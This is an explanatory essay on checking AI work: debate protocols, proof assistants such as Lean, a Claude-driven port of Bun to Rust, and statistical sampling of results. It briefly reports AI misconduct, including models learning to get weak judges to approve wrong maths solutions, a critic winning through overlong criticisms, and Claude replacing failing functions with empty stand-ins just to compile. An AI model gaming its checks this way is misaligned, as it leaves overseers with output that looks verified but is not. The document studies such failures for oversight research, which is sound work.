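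A debate can be much shorter than the argument it settles. Suppose a system claims a result for a calculation of 1,024 steps and must also state the value it reached after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. The first system then states the value in the middle of that half, and the process repeats. Each round halves the disputed part, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one, which the judge checks. If only one step were wrong, a judge who checked a single step at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

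In theory, debate can also settle any problem in PSPACE, provided that both sides play perfectly and the judge can check a single step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One system writes down the result of every elementary operation, and the other points to one that it claims is wrong. For a computation with $s$ operations, the judge reads at most

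$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: the location of the disputed operation, its two inputs and its output. A computation with about a million operations needs 23 bits. This counts bits and not minutes, though, and a single step in a medical or legal argument may take a person an hour to judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The dispute narrows to what one library function does, and then to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the change.

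### Flaws that neither side can find

The opponent in that example could locate the flaw. In an *obfuscated argument*, both systems may detect that there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest system claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent can show that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. If it guesses, it will probably dispute a true claim and lose.

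The judge can't side with an opponent just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. This problem arises in cryptography, and it also arose when people debated physics questions, where a long wrong argument could look much like a long right one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that avoids the problem. An honest system could win with a manageable amount of computation, but the systems have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

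*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, gives the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims to continue with and bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. So the prover has to find a flaw in the probabilities, whereas the opponent in the original game had to find the flaw in the argument.

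A simplified, one-round version of the prime-number example shows why this helps. The prover divides the possible factors into four ranges, exactly one of which contains the smaller factor, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim that a range contains no factor a 75% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Its average gain is

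$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

The estimator can still reject the prover's main claim without identifying which of the four smaller claims is false, because it can establish that one of them is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own against a dishonest prover with computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only under certain conditions:

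- It can correctly answer every smaller claim it raises.
- Its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion.
- People judge the final claims correctly.

Each step must also involve only a few smaller claims, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about 17 million for eight.

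The stability condition suits arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, most of the studies will still support it even if nearly a quarter of the favourable ones turn out to be flawed. A long proof in which every step is essential is much less stable, because small doubts about the steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. To avoid accepting wrong arguments, the protocol rejects even a correct one if an honest prover can't find a stable version of it.

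Stability was also hard to define. Three of the paper's six authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

### People and weaker models as judges

These theorems assume a judge who gets the last step right. Researchers have therefore tested whether debate helps people, or AI models weaker than the debaters, choose the right answer. Many compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

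*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote passages, which a program checked against the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as supersonic passenger flight and "mirror life". Across its experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy.

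The table shows accuracy without help and after each kind of argument. Khan's team measured accuracy without help separately, while the other two studies asked the same people before and after the argument.

| Study and judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
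| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better than consultancy in every row, but the gains in the first two were large because the judges couldn't read the story and the debaters showed them parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that judges who could read the source text did better than those who saw only a debate. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths and logic, debate improved little or not at all on letting the judge answer alone.

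People in the 2026 study chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small for their 57.6% accuracy after debate to be clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making these people reliable judges. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

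When AI models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. In these pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected about as many right solutions as they did under consultancy.

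In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a critic who supplies an input on which the program fails, rather than just an opinion, gives the judge something small and decisive to check.

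Training is a harder test, because the systems can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to approve wrong solutions, much as the models in Wen's study did with people. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

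The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Most of these debates had at most three rounds of free argument and did not narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving it. In the 2024 study of nine tasks, cutting the rounds from three to one made no significant difference. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism did as well as a longer exchange. The experiments show that a good critic can help a judge, but they do not show that people can follow a ten-round dispute to the one step that decides it.

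### Models that prove each answer

A developer can also replace the human judge with a fixed program. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is right. Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on human–LLM deliberation that the verifier checks every answer the model gives in use and must be sound against any prover. Only the model's success at convincing the verifier is measured as an average over typical inputs.

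The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a model claims that the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. It adds that

$$21 = 7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1{,}071.$$

The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

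This check applies to the particular answer under review, unlike a good test record. If the model fails to convince the verifier, its answer may still be right, and the reviewer can escalate it. But *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to write a sound verifier for each kind of task. In prover-verifier training, the verifier is a trained model and can be fooled.

### Tasks with the right structure

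The strongest guarantees apply to computation. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) develops interactive checks for calculations with matrices. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results with an interactive proof. A model checker is a program that tests whether a hardware or software design can ever violate a given rule. In both cases, someone still has to decide whether the calculation or the rule was the right one.

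Other work has enough structure for an opponent to be useful, though without the same guarantee.

| Work | What the reviewer can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long calculation with recorded intermediate values | One disputed step | An error the opponent didn't find |
| Change to a program | An input on which it is said to fail | A failure nobody thought to test |
| Answer based on a long document | A quoted passage and the text around it | A relevant passage that neither side quoted |
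| Conclusion from many studies | A disputed study or the rule for including studies | A flaw shared by most of the studies |

These methods work poorly for forecasts and judgements based on experience. A doctor may recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of similar patients, and a model may have learned a comparable pattern from its training data. Either may be unable to break the judgement into steps that someone else could check.

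Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks when a team tests an AI critic on work of known quality. The first is whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does alone, and the second is whether the judge then verifies the criticism. If the critic is no better than the judge, a debate between two systems gives the judge more to read but little more evidence.

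## When a machine has checked the proof or run the tests, what is left for people?

A debate can narrow a dispute to a single step, but someone still has to judge that step. If an argument is precise enough to write in a formal language, a program can check every step, so nobody has to choose which ones to check. Mathematicians have used such programs, called *proof assistants*, for decades. AI companies now use one of them, Lean, to check proofs that few people have read.

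### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines a number $n$ as even if there is a whole number $k$ with $n = 2k$. They then state the theorem formally: for all $m$ and $n$, if both are even, so is $m + n$. The proof takes the whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$ and shows that $2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$, so $a + b$ is the whole number the definition requires.

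Lean stores the proof as an expression that records which rule or earlier theorem justifies each step. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the expression if any step breaks the rules. People rarely write these expressions by hand. They give short commands and let search programs, or now language models, fill in the details. These programs don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

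Someone who accepts the kernel's verdict never needs to open the proof, however long it is. But that person still has to confirm several things that the kernel can't:

- The formal statement means the same as the theorem in words.
- The definitions behind it are the intended ones.
- The proof adds no unusual axioms and leaves no gaps. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and a built-in command lists those behind any theorem. An author can add others, including one that simply asserts the hard part. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning.
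- The kernel and the build are sound. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and code that runs during a build can bypass the kernel. A reviewer can guard against both by running the finished proof through a separately written checker.
- The result is new, if its author claims that it is.

### A proof of the wrong theorem

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it, but the kernel would accept this:

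```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ d, d ∣ n ∧ (d = 1 ∨ d = n)

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) :=
  fun N => ⟨N + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self N,
    ⟨1, one_dvd _, Or.inl rfl⟩,
    ⟨1, one_dvd _, Or.inl rfl⟩⟩
```

The theorem uses a wrong definition of "prime", though its statement looks right: for every number N, there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A prime is a number above 1 whose *every* divisor is 1 or itself, but this definition requires only that *some* divisor be 1 or the number itself. Since 1 divides everything, every number counts as prime, and the proof simply uses p = N + 1.

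A reviewer can test a definition by trying to prove something false with it. The numbers p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime only for 3, 5 and 7, because one of the three is always divisible by 3. With the definition above, almost the same proof gives infinitely many such triples. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its instructions to an AI auditor describe an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof of a major theorem as welcome, because it would suggest that somebody formalised the theorem wrongly.

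Such mistakes happen in practice. In a Lean forum discussion of problems that OpenAI had used to showcase a theorem prover, a reader noticed that one formal statement gave a formula for the function f instead of g. The proof was still valid for the statement as written, but Polu (2022), who worked on the project, agreed that the mistake made the problem much easier than the original. He added that student contractors had written the statements and that people naturally make mistakes.

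A formal statement can also assume too much. If the theorem about even numbers assumed that $m + n$ is even, its proof would be trivial. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a formal theorem assumes some facts that the original paper derives. The formal theorem can then be strictly weaker than the original one.

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, shows both the value of formalising and this weakness. Its author had GPT-5.6 Sol work on a Lean version for eight days. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in the written argument that several independent AI reviews had missed. But after the eight days, the author compared the Lean version with the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions the paper didn't make, which took further work to remove.

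This comparison takes expertise, but much less reading than checking the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption of a formal theorem beside the sentence of the paper it comes from, and marks those that are not in the text. One of its Lean versions is about 26,000 lines long, but an author can check a theorem's assumptions one by one without reading the proofs.

### A right theorem with a different proof

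Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since that gives −1 at $x = 0$ and the polynomial gives 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. Somebody who saw only that the Lean file compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

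Bastounis and colleagues found a more technical mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI claimed to have shown that solutions can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest estimates in the Lean files are weaker because they need five. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof supports the final theorem, but that the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

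How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to rely on. An engineer who needs only the final theorem can ignore a weaker intermediate estimate, but a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a perfect automatic translator is impossible because no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean file, and an AI can help. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that part of the paper, it reported the missing derivative in under four minutes.

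### Can a proof that nobody can read give knowledge?

Philosophers argued about this question long before language models. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them, which nobody could repeat by hand.

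Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that a traditional proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and check it. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had to trust that a machine had done what its programmers intended, which Tymoczko regarded as something like relying on an experiment. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had to accept that mathematical knowledge can rest on empirical evidence. He compared the computer to an imaginary genius named Simon, whose colleagues come to accept results because "Simon says".

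Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. A computer gives them another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that accepting these takes some trust in whoever did them.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. It is no easier for a person to check than Appel and Haken's proof, but readers now have to trust Coq's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, instead of Appel and Haken's programs. The kernel gets more testing because many people use it for unrelated proofs, while few people had reason to test programs that did only one job.

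Tymoczko was right that this trust is partly empirical, but that alone is a weak reason to reject the theorem, because a mathematician's confidence in her own long calculation is also empirical. The comparison with Simon better fits a language model that announces a result without a formal proof. The stronger objection to unreadable proofs is that they don't explain why a theorem is true, which mathematicians also want to know.

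### Three releases in 2026

Three of OpenAI's mathematical releases in 2026 relied on human and machine checking to different degrees.

| Release | Machine check | Human check | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: disproof of the unit distance conjecture | None reported | Outside specialists checked the proof before the announcement | Others simplified and built on it |
| August: ten results | Lean proofs of the main theorems of all ten | Reviews of varying depth after release | OpenAI corrected its claims of novelty |
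| October: 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results | Scattered, mostly after release | OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen |

The May result concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than $n$. An OpenAI model found sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI announced that outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

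Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published their own version of the model's proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They simplified the proof, generalised it somewhat and traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. They also found that part of the model's argument was more complicated than necessary. One explicit value they give for $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is so small that $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ does not reach $2n$ until $n$ has more than $10^{36}$ digits. Nobody could test such a bound by drawing points, so confidence in it has to rest on the proof alone.

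A machine did more of the checking for the August results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the Lean files list no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in the main result of any of the ten. Sienicki and Sienicki also examined 18 reviews collected by their own project. Some reviewers had recalculated constants while others had mainly looked at the structure, and three of the ten results had only one review.

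No confirmed error in a main result remains in those reviews. The reviewers made one early objection by mistake, because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a letter, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the typeset page.

One reviewer of a result about the volume of convex shapes found parts of the manuscript too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision. The result also has a Lean proof, so if the formal statement matches the published theorem, the theorem is true even though a specialist could not follow the written proof. But readers who want to understand or reuse the argument still need a clearer manuscript.

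The main dispute was over novelty. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI first said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The mathematician Stephen Miller objected that the result on packing spheres depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which the proof presented as new. Specialists traced the key step of another result to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI then changed its wording. It had made a worse mistake in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

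On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 42% figure for Lean proofs comes from OpenAI's repository, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

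A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, but a model translating the argument might fix the error without flagging it, as with the cubic polynomial.

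Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs Lean has not checked. Some papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

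At the time of writing, the number of withdrawals is still three, and many of the other results have had no independent check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have been a better use of specialists' time, because they could have concentrated on whether those statements were right and new while OpenAI worked on proofs of the rest.

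### A million lines of new code

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. A test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with what it should be. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner relied on tests in an unusually demanding case. He used the AI model Claude to translate Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with Sumner supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time.

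Sumner, who wrote *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), is an interested party because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun five months earlier. But he describes the mistakes in detail and links to the code. The change added just over a million lines, so to read all of it in those 11 days, he would have had to read about 92,000 lines a day. He read a lot of it beside the original and otherwise relied on three kinds of check.

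| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Mismatched types and, in most of the code, misuse of memory | Code that is valid but does the wrong thing |
| Two AI reviewers for each change | Suspicious logic in the lines they were shown | Anything that looked right to both |
| Existing test suite | Any changed behaviour that one of its tests covers | Behaviour that no test covers |

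The compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage. When Sumner told Claude to make everything compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins compiled but left the program useless. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within hours.

The reviewers were also copies of Claude, but they saw only the changed lines and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught a bug in code that the Rust compiler had accepted. The new code asked a C library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Before then, Rust would automatically free memory that the library still needed, and the library would later free it again. The compiler couldn't warn about this because it doesn't check what a C library does.

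The test suite made over a million comparisons on Linux. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. He had not removed or skipped any. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- An instruction to update a list of files sat inside an internal check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so the list stopped updating. The developers' own version worked.
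- The old program ignored a stray last byte in certain text files. The new one crashed.
- A temporary value that nobody replaced cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the limit.
- A formatting error made the package name "oxfmt" appear as "oxfmtr".

A test could have caught each of these, but only if someone had thought to test a file with an odd number of bytes or a project with 300,000 long file names. People have found nineteen so far, and there may be more.

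The port still looks like a success. Anthropic has used the new version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed in July that Claude Code included it. Sumner reports that Bun's upcoming release fixes 128 bugs from the previous version.

This was a favourable case, though, because the old program defined the right behaviour and people had built up the tests before Claude wrote any of the new code. A team that asks an AI for new software has no old version to compare it with. If the same AI also writes the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can appear in both the code and the tests, and every test will pass.

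### What a proof adds to tests

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof can cover every input at once. An attempt to prove that Bun's new text conversion always gave the same result as the old one would have failed at files of odd length, even if nobody had thought of them.

But a proof needs a formal *specification* of what the program should do, and the specification can be wrong in the same way as the definition of a prime. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, including repeated ones.

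The gain is large when the specification is good. CompCert is a C compiler whose core comes with a formal proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers on large numbers of random programs. They found errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts the proof did not cover.

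Proofs of this kind have taken a lot of human work. The first proof of seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. AI is reducing the time needed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the formalisation and verification of the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours.

Writing the specification may become the harder part. Nobody has a complete formal description of what Bun should do, and one that covered all its features might be too long for anyone to check. Sumner's team instead runs automatically generated inputs around the clock through the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this testing has led to about 15 proposed fixes, and a person reviews each one.

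## Which results should a person check, and how many?

A person can review each of the fifteen or so fixes proposed for Bun, but a team that receives thousands of results a week has to leave most of them unchecked. The team needs a way to decide which results a person should check, and how many it must check to judge how reliable the rest are.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a result is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong result gets through, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and $c$ the cost of the review. A person should review the result when

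$$p \times L \times d > c.$$

If a review costs £20, an error costs £2,000 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the cost of the review equals the expected saving when the probability of an error, $p$, is 20/(2,000 × 0.7), or about 1.4%. In these invented cases, each review costs £20, and the threshold changes a lot with the cost of an error or the share of errors the reviewer catches.

| Result | Loss from an error | Chance that the reviewer catches it | Review if the chance of error is above |
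|---|---|---|---|
| Price in an internal draft | £200 | 70% | 14% |
| Price in a quote to a customer | £2,000 | 70% | 1.4% |
| The same quote, but the reviewer has no price list | £2,000 | 20% | 5% |
| Price in a ten-year contract | £200,000 | 70% | 0.014% (1 in 7,000) |

Reviewers also reject some correct results. Suppose they reject 5% of correct quotes, and each false rejection costs £200 in delay and rework. The threshold for the ordinary quote then rises from 1.4% to about 2.1%.

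When time is short, the reviewer should start with the result where an hour of work prevents the most loss, which may not be the result most likely to be wrong. Suppose a press release has a 10% chance of a £500 mistake and takes ten minutes to review. A reviewer who catches 90% of such mistakes prevents an average loss of £45, or £270 per hour of review. A contract has a 1% chance of a £50,000 mistake and takes an hour to review. A reviewer who catches 60% of those mistakes prevents an average loss of £300, so the contract should come first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

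The loss from a mistake depends partly on how easily the team can undo it. If a program keeps deleted files for a month, the team can restore a wrongly deleted file in a few minutes, but if it erases files at once, the team may lose years of work. Making an action reversible can therefore prevent more loss than reviewing it.

It is safer to check every result when a single error could kill someone or bankrupt the firm. An average is a poor guide in these cases because savings on other results can't make up for such an error. The rule also requires an estimate of $p$, and nobody can tell by looking at a contract whether its chance of error is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000.

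### What a clean sample shows

A team can estimate the overall error rate by checking a random sample. If a share $q$ of results is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen results are all correct is $(1-q)^n$. For $q$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this chance is about 4.9%, and it is smaller for any larger $q$. So if a team checks 300 random results and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

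For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly

$$q < \frac{3}{n}.$$

A sample of 300 with no errors is reassuring, but the error rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 errors in 10,000 results. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 checks with no errors. One error in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

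The number of results a person needs to check barely depends on the size of the batch. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, it supports nearly the same upper limit on the error rate for a million results as for 10,000, so sampling takes relatively little work for large batches.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The team chose the sample at random. If it checked the first 300 results, or the 300 shortest, the bound says nothing about later or longer ones.
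- The checkers recognise errors. If they catch only 70% of them, 300 apparently clean results support a rate of about 1.4%, not 1%. Reviewers often miss more than that.
- The system and its work stay the same. After a model update or a new kind of task, the old sample describes a system that the team no longer uses.

Random sampling gives little protection against rare disasters. If one result in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 will contain none 97% of the time. If a batch of 10,000 contains exactly one such result, a person has to check 9,500 results for a 95% chance of finding it. It is better to work out in advance which results could do great harm, such as large payments or drug doses, check all of those, and sample the rest.

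### Sampling what nobody read

Lawyers have argued for years about how to sample work done with a machine's help. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search through millions. A document is *responsive* if it matches a demand. In a common form of *technology-assisted review*, lawyers mark documents as responsive or not, and software learns from their decisions which of the remaining documents to show them next. They stop when few responsive documents are turning up, so most of the collection may go unread.

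The other side wants to know the *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the review found. The usual check is an *elusion test*, which samples only the discarded documents and counts the responsive ones among them. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that this test is popular partly because responsive documents can be very rare. If one document in a thousand is responsive, a random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection will contain about three responsive documents, too few for a useful estimate of recall.

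But an elusion test can't find responsive documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a wider test, with random samples of 500 documents that the review had marked responsive, 500 that people had marked non-responsive and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The reviewing side had to mix all 3,000 and give them to a lawyer who knew the case but didn't know which sample each document came from or how anyone had marked it.

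ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much the two tests can differ, using an invented collection of five million documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive by people | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked non-responsive by people | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Read by nobody | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

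An elusion test takes the 250,000 documents marked responsive at face value and adds only the 80,000 in the unread pile. It gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The court's method gives

$$\frac{225{,}000}{225{,}000 + 300{,}000 + 80{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

The example is extreme, since the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 responsive documents. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has also advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But a real review showed a similar gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. A team of 24 people worked for 1,123 hours with conventional review software. An elusion test found no responsive documents in the discard pile, which gave an estimated recall of 100%. When an expert who did not know the team's decisions marked a random sample of 1,000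 documents from the whole collection, the estimated recall was 64%.

A generative AI tool reached 88% on the same sample, with 18 hours of one lawyer's time, but it also flagged more non-responsive documents. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the margin of error on the 64% is about 11 percentage points. The expert's judgments were also an imperfect standard. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasons for flagging documents he had rejected, he changed his mind on ten. He had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, unless the AI's reasons misled him on some of them. The researchers did not test whether such reasons could also make him reject documents he had marked responsive.

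ACEDS reports that courts in two later cases, one over assaults on Uber passengers and one over insulin prices, rejected proposals to rely on an elusion test alone. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no authority has yet declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive.

Under the Illinois order, a recall of 70–80% is consistent with a good review but doesn't prove the review was good. The parties also have to look at what the review missed. A hundred missed copies of a newsletter matter less than one missed email in which rivals agree on a price. A team that samples AI results should also record how serious each error is, since the cost rule can't be applied with an error rate alone.

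### Sending the doubtful results to a person

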